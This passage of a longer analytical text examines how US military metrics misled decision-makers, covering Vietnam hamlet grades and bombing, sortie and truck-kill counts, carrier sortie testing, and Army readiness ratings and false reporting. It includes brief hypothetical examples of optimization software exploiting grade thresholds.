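The researchers found little sign that advisers were inflating grades to please their superiors. Provincial staff all denied using the grades to judge an adviser's performance, and only one adviser in 40 admitted to considering how his superior would react to them. Two said the South Vietnamese district chief had pressed them about particular hamlets, without success. Much of this evidence depends on what officers were willing to tell an interviewer, even anonymously. The researchers also checked the grades and found no steady rise over an adviser's tour, but they conceded that advisers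 might not be reporting declines. They warned that the pressure could grow as the system became more prominent, and urged the army to reward accuracy rather than progress.

David Donovan, who watched advisers collect the data, was harsher in a later memoir. He wrote that overworked advisers rushed the job or gave it to subordinates, and that they raised their answers over time to feign progress. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2017), the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin reply that one officer's experience may not have been typical and that scores tended to fall in the years they study. Falling scores don't rule out exaggeration, however, because advisers could have exaggerated while conditions were getting worse.

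### From an adviser's judgment to an algorithm

Two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' subjective grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets. The government then hired a defense consulting firm to design a more objective measure. From July 1969, advisers and their subordinates worked with South Vietnamese officials to answer 169 monthly and quarterly questions about each hamlet, such as whether a guerrilla squad was active and whether the local government collected taxes. A mainframe computer, rather than the advisers, then graded the hamlet based on the answers.

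The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and scored each group with Bayes's rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. It began by treating all five grades as equally likely. For each answer, it looked up how probable that answer would be in an A hamlet, a B hamlet and so on, and revised the probability of each grade accordingly:

P(grade given answer) = P(answer given grade) × P(grade) ÷ P(answer)

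Suppose a group contains only one question, whether armed guerrillas entered the hamlet that month, and the answer is yes. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Grade | Points | Chance of a "yes" in such a hamlet | Probability of the grade after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5% | 3.3% |
| B | 4 | 10% | 6.7% |
| C | 3 | 25% | 16.7% |
| D | 2 | 50% | 33.3% |
| E | 1 | 60% | 40.0% |

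The program multiplied the points by the final probabilities and added the results, which here gives a score of 2.0, or a D. With more questions, it would have repeated the revision for each answer before calculating the score. It then rounded the score to the nearest whole number and combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one grade for the hamlet. When it combined two scores, it averaged them and rounded down.

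The result still depended on opinion. The designers got the probabilities for one group of questions by sending field officers a survey that began "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' estimates varied widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. The new method did make cheating harder, because the probabilities were classified. An adviser could still give a false answer, but he could not easily work out which answers would raise a hamlet from a C to a B.

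### Why nearly identical hamlets got different grades

Suppose two hamlets both score 4.7 on one group of questions, but on another group the first scores 4.49 and the second 4.50. The program rounds the first hamlet's scores to 5 and 4, averages them to 4.5 and rounds that down to 4, a B. It rounds both of the second hamlet's scores to 5, which gives an A. The 0.01 difference changes the grade, and the planners who received the grades never saw the unrounded scores. Small differences can change the result in any system that turns a continuous measure into grades, including the readiness ratings that US forces give their own units.

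The air force used the grades to plan its weekly bombing missions, along with enemy movements, friendly troop positions and other factors. Dell and Querubin cite studies compiled by Thomas Thayer, from the Pentagon's systems analysis office, showing that more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to current intelligence. Commanders had a quota of flights to assign, and as the air war grew they had reduced the number of questions a planner needed to answer before assigning one. Having a grade for every hamlet was convenient for assigning flights, even though Pool and colleagues had warned that the original system was not reliable enough for planning hamlet by hamlet.

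Planners may have bombed hamlets where the insurgency was already growing, so a simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets could be misleading. Dell and Querubin used the rounding of the scores to address this problem. They reconstructed the unrounded scores from the original data tapes and probability tables, then compared hamlets just below a rounding threshold with hamlets just above it. The two groups had experienced similar levels of bombing and Viet Cong attacks beforehand.

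After the computer assigned the grades, hamlets just below a threshold suffered more strikes than those just above it. In a given month, a hamlet that barely earned an A had about a 5 percent chance of a strike nearby, while one that barely missed it had about 10 percent. At the boundary between D and E, the chance rose from about 55 to nearly 75 percent. Across all thresholds, falling just below one added 5.4 percentage points to the share of months with strikes in the next quarter, from an average of 28 percent.

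The grade must have caused the extra strikes, because the jump did not appear during a trial in 1969, when the computer calculated scores but nobody distributed them. The grade also had no detectable immediate effect on where ground troops, naval forces or development teams went. If the grade affected a hamlet only through bombing, any later difference between the two groups must come from the extra strikes.

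Dell and Querubin estimate the effect of bombing essentially by dividing the difference in an outcome by the difference in strikes. Hamlets just below a threshold were about 3.6 points less likely to be in a high-security group the next quarter. Dividing 3.6 by the 5.4-point difference in strikes gives 0.67, the estimated effect of going from no months with strikes to strikes every month. At the average strike rate of 28 percent, the estimated loss is about 19 points.

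### What the bombing did

Most estimates cover the whole period until the American withdrawal. The table gives the estimated change when a hamlet went from no strikes to the average of strikes in about one month in four.

| Outcome | Estimated change, in percentage points | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hamlet in the high-security group | −17 | 68% |
| Armed Viet Cong present | +15 | 19% |
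| Village guerrilla squad active | +27 | 38% |
| Viet Cong political organization active | +25 | 25% |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | +9 | 16% |
| Local government systematically collects taxes | −25 | 70% |
| All posts on the village committee filled | −21 | 84% |
| Access to a primary school | −16 | 88% |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | −13 | 29% |

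The guerrilla squads matter most for interpreting these results because their members came from the village itself. If bombing had only drawn in Viet Cong units from elsewhere, the squads would not have become more common. The researchers also found little effect on neighboring areas, mostly in the same direction as in the bombed areas.

American officials had expected the opposite, that firepower would wear down the insurgents and deter villagers from helping them. One leaflet showed a ruined village with the warning "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this". But unarmed villagers could hardly make armed guerrillas leave, and the bombing was not precise enough to spare people who stayed out of the war. Half the bombs dropped by the F-105, a common bomber, could be expected to land more than 447 feet from the target. Dell and Querubin think anger over civilian deaths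 is the most likely explanation, since the economic damage appeared later and was weaker than the effect on security. They do not rule out that poverty also pushed people to join the insurgents.

A second comparison fits this account. The marines ran the war in the northernmost part of South Vietnam, and the army in the region next to it. The marines relied more than the army on small units living among villagers and on development aid. They had also developed a pacification metric that the CIA used as a template for the first HES. Near the boundary, the Viet Cong attacked hamlets on the marines' side less often, and schools and health care were better there. The Viet Cong's political organization was about equally active on both sides. The two services also differed in other ways, such as how they rotated officers, so this evidence is less conclusive than the evidence from rounding.

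The bombing estimates are imprecise. The standard error of the estimate for guerrilla squads implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 49 points, and the results for attacks and civic groups fall just short of conventional statistical significance. The strike data also mix air attacks with artillery fire, but Dell and Querubin attribute the effects mainly to air attacks because the grades did not change what ground troops did.

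Most of the outcome data come from the same questionnaires as the grades, so an adviser who misreported after a strike could have distorted them. But evidence from other sources is similar. In surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just below a threshold reported more Viet Cong terrorism and rated the police as less effective. In military records, American operations increased over time near the more heavily bombed hamlets, which is consistent with worsening security there.

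The results apply only to strikes that a slightly better grade would have prevented. Planners with good intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever the grade, and those strikes may have worked better. About four-fifths of the hamlets in the sample were near the boundaries between A and B or B and C, so the study provides little evidence about the least secure places. Bombardment may not backfire in every war. Dell and Querubin cite a 2009 study of Chechnya by Jason Lyall, which found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in villages that Russian forces had shelled.

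### A low score as a reason to bomb

In South Vietnam, bombing a hamlet made it less secure, so the advisers' next answers lowered its score, which made another strike more likely. The planners' mistake was to treat insecurity as a reason to bomb. This was not a simple case of Goodhart's law, because large changes in the score matched real changes in security fairly well, and the cycle did not require anyone to falsify answers. Even an officer who cared only about raising the grades should have avoided bombing the hamlets near the thresholds.

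More questions and a better formula could not correct that mistake, because a grade shows how secure a hamlet is, not what would make it more secure. Daddis, whom Dell and Querubin quote, similarly argues that the main failing came "not from a lack of effort" in collecting the data but from relying on summary statistics without asking what they implied about policy. Komer, who had run the pacification program, wrote in 1970 that making full use of the HES "may have to be left to the academic community".

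An analyst at the time could have noticed that bombed hamlets were doing worse, since Dell and Querubin get similar estimates from an ordinary regression without the thresholds. But a planner could have replied that the air force was bombing those hamlets because they were in trouble, and cited their falling grades as a reason to send more aircraft.

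## Sortie rates and truck kills in the air war over North Vietnam and Laos

Commanders in South Vietnam had a quota of flights to assign because the American air forces planned and judged much of their work by the number of sorties. Sorties are easy to count, so a headquarters can have a nearly exact total the same evening. Each flight also uses a fairly predictable amount of fuel, maintenance and crew time, which makes the total useful for justifying a budget.

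*The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, describes how commanders bargained in sorties. Seventh Air Force, the headquarters that directed most of the air war, eased a dispute over who controlled Marine aircraft by setting aside some sorties for Marine commanders to use as they liked. In 1971, General Abrams argued that South Vietnam needed up to 1,000 sorties a month by B-52 bombers and 8,000 to 10,000 by smaller aircraft, but neither his figures nor the Marine allotment specified what the aircraft would achieve.

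### Sorties over North Vietnam

From March 1965 until late 1968, the United States bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. President Johnson hoped that gradually heavier attacks would persuade Hanoi to stop supporting the war in the South. In December 1965, the Air Force and the Navy began to divide the country into zones called route packages. According to Welsh, the Navy attacked targets near the coast and the Air Force attacked those farther inland. Because each service had its own territory, their totals were easy to compare.

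Pilots and historians have described a contest between the Air Force and Navy to fly the most sorties. They have also reported that during a bomb shortage in 1966, some aircraft took off with partial loads to keep sortie counts up. It is hard to tell from the totals how common this was, because each flight counted as one sortie regardless of its bomb load.

Suppose a wing has 300 tons of bombs for the week and each aircraft can carry three tons. The wing can fly 100 sorties with full loads or 150 with two tons each. Both plans drop the same tonnage, but the second raises the sortie count by half and exposes crews to antiaircraft fire 50 more times. There can be good reasons to fly light, such as a distant target or a need to keep aircraft overhead longer. A headquarters that looks only at sorties can't tell whether the wing flew light for those reasons or to raise the count.

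Sorties were a poor guide to results even when crews carried full loads. The CIA's *Comments on Ambassador Sullivan's Cable on Air Operation in Laos, November 1967* (1967) compares monthly attack sorties with the number of trucks that pilots reported destroying or damaging. American aircraft flew 81,670 attack sorties over North Vietnam in 1966 and 100,987 in the first eleven months of 1967. Both periods averaged 22 sorties per truck, but the monthly results varied widely. From August to September 1966, sorties rose by 9 percent while the number of trucks reported hit fell by 38 percent. Trucks were only one kind of target, so these figures do not measure the whole campaign, but they show that one month's sorties could produce far less than another's.

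The contrast was greater in Laos, where American aircraft flew about 4,400 attack sorties in November 1966 and about as many in November 1967. Pilots reported hitting 125 trucks in the first month and 729 in the second. The CIA attributed the increase to good weather and heavier traffic, and suggested that inexperienced drivers might have made the convoys easier to find. It also suspected that pilots had changed what they counted as a destroyed truck.

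The number of sorties over Laos depended partly on how many aircraft could not be used elsewhere. In November 1967, bad weather over North Vietnam made some aircraft available for Laos. A year later, sorties into the main target area in Laos doubled, according to Nalty, on the day after Johnson stopped the bombing of the North, though the number of worthwhile targets there presumably did not.

Clodfelter's *Air Power and Limited War* concludes that Rolling Thunder contributed little to Johnson's political goal for South Vietnam. It partly blames Johnson's restrictions on the bombing, but also civilian leaders who could not agree on its purpose and air commanders who kept believing in the value of destroying vital industries. The communist forces in the South fought infrequently and needed few supplies from outside. By 1969, the more pessimistic officials in Washington believed that ten to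 fifteen truckloads a day were enough to sustain them. Thousands more sorties could therefore destroy a great deal in the North without stopping the war in the South.

### From a sensor to a strike

By 1966 McNamara had concluded that Rolling Thunder was failing, and he adopted a plan from a group of scientists to watch the enemy's supply routes electronically. The most important route was the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through the forests of southern Laos. The surveillance system became known as Igloo White, and Seventh Air Force used it in seven bombing campaigns, all called Commando Hunt, between November 1968 and the spring of 1972.

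Aircraft dropped two main kinds of sensor along the roads. Acoustic sensors picked up engines and voices, and seismic sensors detected ground vibrations. Relay aircraft passed the signals to a center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where two IBM computers stored and sorted them.

A row of sensors could reveal a convoy's size, direction and speed. If a convoy passed one sensor at 9:00 p.m. and another two miles down the road at 9:10, it was moving at 12 miles an hour and should reach a point four miles farther on at 9:30. Analysts passed such predictions to controllers, who sent aircraft. In one version, fighter crews used radio navigation to drop bomblets on the predicted point without having to find the trucks. The computer helped make the predictions, but officers chose the targets. The center directed aircraft itself during most of the first campaign and afterward mainly advised other controllers.

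Usually, nobody could inspect the results of a strike on the ground. Major General Alton Slay, who ran operations for Seventh Air Force near the end of the campaigns, doubted that anyone could prove "that we killed a single truck" when bombing at night on sensor signals.

The AC-130, a cargo plane with heavy guns and night sensors, was the deadliest aircraft by the official count. In the dry season of 1970–71, Seventh Air Force claimed 20,926 trucks destroyed or damaged and credited AC-130s with 12,741 of them. Crews tried to videotape their attacks, but fires and explosions blinded the cameras, and photo interpreters could confirm no more than half of the reported hits. A confirmed hit did not prove that the truck was beyond repair.

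Officers disagreed about how far to trust claims of truck kills. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, insisted that his crews claimed a kill only if the truck blew up or burned. Another commander thought that the airborne controllers who reported results were telling their superiors what they wanted to hear. For one group of 2,586 strikes on moving trucks in 1970–71, aircrews reported 338 trucks destroyed. According to CHECO (2020), a wartime Air Force report since posted online, analysts considered such reports conservative but had no other measure of the results.

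### Turning trucks into tons

Seventh Air Force wanted to know how much cargo it was stopping, so its analysts converted each reported event into a weight. In the first campaign, they counted 2.09 tons of supplies lost for a destroyed truck and 0.52 tons for a damaged one. They also assigned a weight to each fire and each secondary explosion, a blast that follows a bomb's own and suggests that it hit fuel or ammunition. The calculation was essentially

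cargo lost = 2.09 × trucks destroyed + 0.52 × trucks damaged + tons assigned to fires and explosions

Seventh Air Force reported 4,356 trucks destroyed and 1,653 damaged in that campaign, which comes to almost 10,000 tons of lost cargo, not counting fires or explosions. If half of the trucks reported destroyed had escaped, the total would be about 4,550 tons too high. The analysts started with an estimate of the cargo entering Laos and subtracted such losses, along with supplies that went into storage or that the trail's own troops used. They concluded that only 18 percent of the cargo had reached the battlefields of South Vietnam.

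They estimated enemy deaths on the trail in a similar way, since nobody could count bodies there. They assumed that air attacks killed 5 percent of the soldiers traveling south, or 4,295 of 85,900. For the people who worked on the trail, they multiplied the number of bombs dropped on each kind of target by the expected deaths per bomb. The total came to 20,723. Under this method, dropping more bombs raised the estimated deaths even if the bombs fell in empty forest, so a measure of performance was being treated as a measure of effectiveness. Nalty calls the result "metaphysics rather than mathematics", and the Air Force later stopped making such estimates.

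The estimates of lost cargo stayed in use, although the CIA distrusted them. In October 1970, the CIA's *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* warned Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that the method gave results "at odds with other intelligence". During that year's rainy season, sorties by fighters and other tactical aircraft fell by half from the previous year, from 29,500 to 14,400, though B-52 strikes more than doubled. Seventh Air Force reported 25 percent more trucks destroyed but 25 percent fewer fires and secondary explosions, which usually made up most of the estimated losses. An officer could have cited these figures as evidence of either success or decline. The CIA judged that the enemy had lost little, mainly because so little was moving.

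### More losses than trucks

The truck claims were easier to check because analysts also estimated how many trucks North Vietnam owned and imported. General William Momyer, a former commander of Seventh Air Force, later said that the claims at times came to twice the country's truck inventory. Losses that high are possible only if imports are large enough to replace the destroyed trucks.

By 1967, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had agreed to discount the pilots' reports:

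effective losses = 0.75 × trucks reported destroyed + 0.25 × trucks reported damaged

The CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972) applied a discount to seven years of truck-kill claims to allow for mistakes, for two crews claiming the same truck, and for North Vietnamese mechanics who repaired wrecks or used them for parts.

| Year | Trucks reported destroyed | Losses after the discount | Estimated truck imports |
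|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 358 | 400 | 3,500 |
| 1966 | 4,035 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| 1967 | 6,042 | 5,300 | 6,800 |
| 1968 | 11,243 | 9,500 | 4,700 |
| 1969 | 6,868 | 6,000 | 6,800 |
| 1970 | 8,016 | 7,200 | 5,900 |
| 1971 | 17,757 | 15,200 | 4,000 (preliminary) |
| Total | 54,319 | about 47,500 | 36,400 |

The discounted losses exceed imports by about 11,000 trucks, so the fleet should have almost disappeared, but the CIA estimated that it had roughly doubled, from 10,000–12,000 trucks early in the war to 18,000–23,000. If the estimates of the fleet and the imports were right, North Vietnam had lost only about 23,000 to 30,000 trucks from all causes, including accidents and wear. So even the discounted figure was probably far too high.

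The CIA acknowledged that it might have missed some imports. But for the discounted losses to fit, North Vietnam would have had to import 53,000 to 61,000 trucks, roughly 50 to 65 percent more than the estimate. Some undercounting is likely, especially for 1971, but an error that large would be surprising.

The discount did not adjust for changes in reporting habits. A truck counted as 0.25 of a loss if the pilot reported it damaged and 0.75 if he reported it destroyed. In Laos, pilots reported about half of the trucks they hit as destroyed until November 1967, when the share suddenly rose to nearly three-quarters. The CIA could not explain the change. If the cause was a looser definition of "destroyed", the discounted total would have risen without any additional damage to the enemy.

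In *CIA Memorandum on North Vietnamese Trucks*, a National Security Council summary of the CIA's findings, Negroponte (1972) conceded that truck losses were hard to quantify but said that kills had clearly more than doubled in 1971. The CIA had good reasons to believe in an increase, since more aircraft were attacking Laos and the gunships had improved. But that same year, analysts saw about 6,000 trucks parked in northern North Vietnam, the most they had ever noted there. Floods may have kept some of those trucks off the roads. Even so, a country that had just lost 15,200 trucks and imported about 4,000 would be unlikely to have so many to spare.

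The same kind of check exposed an even more exaggerated claim in 1971. After South Vietnamese troops raided the trail, their general staff told the country's president that the operation had destroyed more than 170,000 tons of ammunition. According to CHECO, 160,000 tons of supplies of every kind entered Laos from North Vietnam during three dry-season campaigns, including the one under way during the raid.

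### How much still got through

Estimates of how much cargo got through differ widely. Seventh Air Force first reported that 11.7 percent of the 60,158 tons that entered Laos in the 1970–71 dry season had reached South Vietnam. Momyer later put the share at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, who had analyzed the war for the Pentagon, thought that more than two-thirds of the cargo that started down the trail reached the battlefield. Major General George Keegan, Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, said air power could impede only 10 to 15 percent of the enemy's logistics.

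The lowest of these figures, about 7,000 tons over 203 days, averages 35 tons a day, and Momyer's estimate averages 74. Two years earlier, Seventh Air Force had considered 43 tons a day necessary for normal military activity. Even the lower average did not mean that the enemy was running out. The communists could build up stocks in quiet months and use them later, so a daily average is weak evidence of whether they could mount an offensive.

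The CIA dismissed the truck-kill calculations as a "numbers game" and argued that analysts should judge the bombing by what the enemy did in South Vietnam. If communist forces could fight when they chose, the bombing had at most inconvenienced them. Enemy activity is a better measure of effectiveness than a truck count, but it is ambiguous. Momyer took the lack of a major attack in the spring of 1971 as proof that the campaign had worked, but Hanoi may have been saving its strength until more American troops had left.

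North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery in March 1972, which weakened Momyer's case. Colonel Herman Gilster, a former Air Force analyst, suggested in reply that the bombing might have provoked the invasion by depleting communist stocks so far that Hanoi had to attack soon or not at all. He also thought shortages might have hampered the offensive. Both possibilities are hard to rule out, but Nalty concludes that the seven campaigns made supplies harder to move without weakening Hanoi's resolve.

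The focus on trucks also distorted what the Americans saw. They had placed most sensors along known roads, while the North Vietnamese also used hidden roads, rivers, footpaths and pipelines. After the invasion, General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, asked how the system had missed so many tanks and guns. C. V. Sturdevant, one of Clay's analysts, replied that it covered only known roads that vehicles could use. More accurate truck counts on those roads would not have revealed traffic on the other routes.

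Trucks were also among the easier losses for North Vietnam to bear, because the Soviet Union, China and eastern Europe supplied them. Hanoi could not replace soldiers from abroad, but for most of the war the Air Force put much less effort into finding those who walked south than into finding trucks. The bombing still killed many people on the trail, and Nalty describes the hardship there as severe. The United States spent more than $2 billion on the surveillance equipment, laser-guided bombs and aircraft modifications, and about $200 million a year to run the system.

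### Testing sortie rates today

Air forces still have good reasons to track sortie rates, which are better suited to measuring capacity than to judging whether a bombing campaign is succeeding. A carrier that can launch only a few aircraft a day is of little use in a major war, and testing its sortie rate can reveal slow elevators, unreliable catapults or a shortage of mechanics. Air bases run similar tests by flying at a wartime pace for a few days.

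The US Navy made the sortie rate a key requirement for its newest carriers, the Ford class. *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier*, part of the fiscal 2025 report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes the test. The crew must fly at the sustained rate for four days and at a higher surge rate for one day. The Navy then uses the results to check a computer model of both the Ford class and the older Nimitz class. Testers also watch flight operations aboard a Nimitz-class carrier.

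The Navy planned the four-day trial for June 2025 but called it off because of equipment maintenance and a crowded schedule. It had not run either trial when the report came out in 2026. Fabey's *Despite extended operational deployments, carrier Ford faces additional testing* reported that by then the USS *Gerald R. Ford* was on an extended deployment and often in combat. The crew said the ship flew enough sorties to meet its commanders' needs, which is useful evidence but does not show how many it could fly if they asked for more.

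The ship had come close to the required number during activities such as carrier qualification, in which pilots practice takeoffs and landings. DOT&E did not accept those results because neither the aircraft's configuration nor the pace matched the wartime mission in the requirement. The crew also had not yet assembled bombs and moved them to the flight deck at the rate that mission would need. A carrier can launch many aircraft in a day if nobody has to load them, so the testers were guarding against much the same problem as the partial loads of 1966.

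The Ford's required sortie rate is open to question. In 2013, DOT&E judged that the ship was unlikely to reach it because the Navy had assumed fair weather, unlimited visibility and no equipment failures that would disrupt flying. The office repeated the criticism in its report for fiscal 2021, although Defense Daily reported that a Navy official said the ship could meet its goals. DOT&E planned to compare the Ford with the rates that Nimitz-class carriers had achieved, so the ship could miss its target and still be judged an improvement.

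### What a scheduling algorithm would leave out

Planning flights and repairs is a plausible job for machine learning. A planner has to fit aircraft, crews, spare parts and inspections together, and one breakdown can upset the whole day. A simple objective for such a program would be to maximize

sorties completed − penalty × repairs overdue

The penalty would make the program less likely to fly aircraft until they broke down. But the objective doesn't measure whether an aircraft carried a full load, reached a useful target or arrived when the enemy was there.

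The Commando Hunt campaigns show how such an omission could matter. According to Nalty, planners tended to bring daytime aircraft home in the late afternoon, around when ground crews changed shifts, so that the two shifts could coordinate. The gunships could not arrive until dark because antiaircraft gunners would have seen them against the evening sky. North Vietnamese drivers learned to use this gap, and in the last campaign they ran convoys during it with little risk.

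Suppose a program that maximizes sorties must choose between two plans for an air base. The first produces 60 sorties and has every aircraft back before the shift change. The second keeps some aircraft out until dark and produces 54. If neither plan delays repairs, the program will choose the first, even if most of the enemy's trucks move at dusk. This is inferred from the program's objective, not observed in a system in service, but human planners made a similar choice in Laos. A commander could tell the program to cover dusk as well, but the drivers might then switch to another hour, and no one could tell from the sortie total.

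## Readiness ratings in the US armed forces

Most military units spend most of their time not fighting, so their headquarters has no enemy dead or wrecked trucks to count. To know which units it could send to a war next month, it has each commander grade their own unit. The Pentagon defines readiness as the ability of forces "to fight and meet the demands of assigned missions". A readiness rating is a proxy for that ability, based mostly on people, equipment and training.

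The ratings affect budgets as well as war plans. Congress often uses them as a key input in deciding how much to spend on defense, according to *The Fundamentals of Military Readiness* (Herrera, 2020), a guide for members of Congress. The Army has tried to keep the ratings from affecting careers. In an earlier edition of its reporting regulation, which GlobalSpec reproduces, it warned that the unit status report "is not a unit report card" and that superiors should not use it to compare commanders.

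### How a unit gets its rating

The main rating is the C-level. A C-1 unit has the people, equipment and training for its full wartime mission, a C-2 unit for most of it, and a C-3 unit for many parts of it. A C-4 unit needs more resources or training before it can take on that mission. A C-5 unit is going through a change that headquarters has ordered, such as a conversion to new equipment.

The commander first works out four separate grades, each from 1 (best) to 4:

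| Grade | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Personnel (P) | Available soldiers, qualified soldiers and senior soldiers, each as a share of the number required |
| Equipment on hand (S) | Equipment the unit has or could get within 72 hours, as a share of what it requires |
| Equipment condition (R) | Share of the unit's important equipment that works |
| Training (T) | How well the unit performs its essential tasks |

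For personnel, the U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting* (2010) sets these bands, although the Army issued a newer edition in 2022:

| Personnel grade | Available soldiers | Available soldiers qualified for their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| P-1 | 90–100% | 85–100% |
| P-2 | 80–89% | 75–84% |
| P-3 | 70–79% | 65–74% |
| P-4 | 69% or less | 64% or less |

A unit's personnel grade is the lowest grade it gets on any personnel measure. A battalion with 95 percent of its required soldiers is rated only P-2 if 78 percent of the required number are qualified. Equipment is graded the same way, so a tank battalion can have every radio and truck it needs and still get a poor grade because it lacks tanks.

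Training leaves more to judgment. The commander marks each essential task as trained, needing practice or untrained, and these marks earn 3, 2 and 1 points. In the method Herrera describes, the score is

training score = points earned ÷ (3 × number of tasks) × 100

One debatable judgment can change a unit's grade. In Herrera's example, a unit is trained in two of its five tasks, needs practice in two and is untrained in one. It earns 11 of 15 points, or 73.3 percent, which would normally make it T-2, but a unit with an untrained task drops to T-3. If the commander decides that the soldiers merely need practice at the fifth task, the score rises to 80 percent and the penalty no longer applies, so the unit is at least T-2.

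The C-level is the lowest of the four grades, so a unit graded P-1, S-1, R-1 and T-3 is C-3. A surplus of trucks cannot mask poor training, as it could if the grades were averaged. The commander can raise the rating only by improving the weakest area.

Commanders cannot alter the four grades, but they can change the overall rating. Under the 2010 regulation, a battalion commander may raise or lower it by one level without approval, and by two with approval from a colonel or an equivalent civilian. Only Army headquarters can approve a change of three. Some discretion is reasonable because morale, discipline and leadership matter in war, and the formula includes none of them. For example, American units that trained Ukrainian soldiers described gains in morale and in their own skills that their readiness reports might not show, according to *Military Readiness* (Maurer, 2025), testimony from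 an official of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

Separately, the commander judges whether the unit can carry out each essential task, answering "yes", "qualified yes" or "no". The commander uses no formula for these answers, but under the Army's rule for combining them, a single "no" makes the answer for the whole mission "no".

The two kinds of rating sometimes conflict. The Army considers it illogical for a C-4 unit to report that it can do its mission, and requires an explanation if it does. Yet GAO's *Military Readiness* (2011) found that the share of C-4 units answering "yes" rose from 14.2 percent in January 2009 to 21.5 percent two years later. Some commanders may have known that their units could manage with fewer people than the official tables required, while others may have been reluctant to say "no". Some of the reports GAO sampled lacked the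 required explanation, so readers could not tell which reason applied.

GAO also objected to the Army's rule that units just back from a deployment report C-5 for a fixed period, whatever their actual state. The rule was meant to show planners which units were recovering, but it made an exhausted unit look the same as one that could have handled an emergency. The Pentagon rejected GAO's recommendation to mark returning units some other way, arguing that decision makers had other data.

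### Moving soldiers across a cutoff

Suppose three battalions need 100 soldiers each and have 96, 89 and 79 available. Their personnel grades are P-1, P-2 and P-3. A brigade headquarters can raise two of these grades without finding a single new soldier:

| Battalion | Before | Grade | After moving six soldiers | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96 | P-1 | 90 | P-1 |
| Second | 89 | P-2 | 90 | P-1 |
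| Third | 79 | P-3 | 84 | P-2 |

The example assumes that the soldiers have the right skills and ranks, and that only the number available limits the grades. The brigade has 264 soldiers before and after, but one illness in either of the first two battalions would now lower that battalion's grade by one.

The brigade could get the same three grades by moving two soldiers instead of six. Transferring one soldier from the first battalion to each of the other two would leave 94, 90 and 80. Improving the report with the fewest transfers means moving people into units just short of a cutoff, which may not be the units that need them most.

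Under the Army's 2010 regulation, commanders are not supposed to move soldiers between units, "breaking up cohesive groups", solely for reporting purposes. But doing so does not lower the personnel grade, because turnover is not part of it. The report lists turnover, the number of soldiers who left in the past three months as a share of those assigned, but for the grade, a newly formed crew counts the same as one that has trained together for a year.

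Software could search for such moves across a whole force. If ten battalions each need 100 soldiers and have 75, all ten are P-3. A program designed only to maximize the number of battalions at P-2 or better would put 80 soldiers in each of nine battalions and leave the tenth with 30. The share of battalions meeting the standard would rise from zero to 90 percent with the same 750 soldiers. This example is hypothetical, and the Army is not known to use such a program.

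Concentrating soldiers can be sensible. If a war plan calls for nine battalions, and a battalion becomes much more capable at 80 percent strength, the program's plan is better than keeping ten weak units. But the program would produce the same plan even if capability barely changed between 75 and 80 percent. The rounded hamlet scores in Vietnam had a similar flaw. A penalty for each transfer would discourage wholesale reshuffling, but the program would still make moves that require few transfers, like the two that fixed the brigade's report.

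Congress already requires readiness reports to include the extent of a similar practice with equipment, in which units take parts from one vehicle, ship or aircraft to make another work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. If two helicopters are each missing a different part, taking the needed part from one lets the other fly again. But mechanics have to do extra work, and the grounded helicopter now needs two parts instead of one.

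### False reports in the Army

Someone can also report a high number to headquarters whether or not it is accurate. In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) argued that US Army officers routinely lied in the course of their duties. The two, both retired officers working at the Army War College, held discussions with scores of officers and some civilians, including captains at two training posts, majors at Fort Leavenworth, Pentagon staff, and former battalion and brigade commanders.

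They began with the amount of training the Army required. A 2002 study at the college had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Even a company that did nothing else could have completed only about 86 percent of it. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies were finishing all the mandatory training and paperwork in the cycle that prepared them to deploy. Units could seldom report that they had fallen short, so many reported that they had done everything.

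Officers usually first denied ever making a false report. After about 20 minutes, Wong and Gerras write, they began to mention "fudging" or "checking the box". One captain described squads that picked their smartest member to take an online course nine times, once for each soldier, so that everyone had a certificate. Another had reported month after month that 90 percent of the unit's vehicles were ready, but expected all of them to break down if the unit had to move. Some officers said their ratings of partner forces tended to improve as their tours went on.

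The people receiving these reports often knew that they were wrong. "Nobody believes the data," one officer on the Army staff said. But discounting everyone's figures penalizes honest units. If a staff subtracts ten points from every report, a unit that truthfully reports 85 percent is judged to be at 75, while one that inflates its 85 to 95 is correctly judged to be at 85. *Lying to Ourselves*, a War on the Rocks response to the study, similarly argued that being the only officer who admits to missing a requirement may be ethically right and still destroy a career.

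Wong and Gerras did not take a random sample or count how many officers had lied, so their study cannot show how common false reports were. Most of their examples concern training certificates and other paperwork rather than C-levels, and the example of the captain's vehicles comes closest to a false readiness rating. The 41-day gap is stronger evidence because it does not depend on anyone's confession. It also shows that better character would not have solved the problem, since even an honest commander could not have done all the training.

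They recommended admitting the problem, issuing fewer requirements, and having leaders accept reports of less than full compliance. They suggested that a leader might aim for 100 percent everywhere but be satisfied with a report of 85 percent in some areas, which is close to the level of compliance that was possible according to the 2002 figures.

### Expired certifications before the 2017 collisions

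Accurate reports are of little use if nobody acts on them. In June 2017, the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. In August, the USS *John S. McCain*, another destroyer based in Japan, collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten. Defense One (2021) described 2017 as the year a readiness "crisis" was blamed for those 17 deaths.

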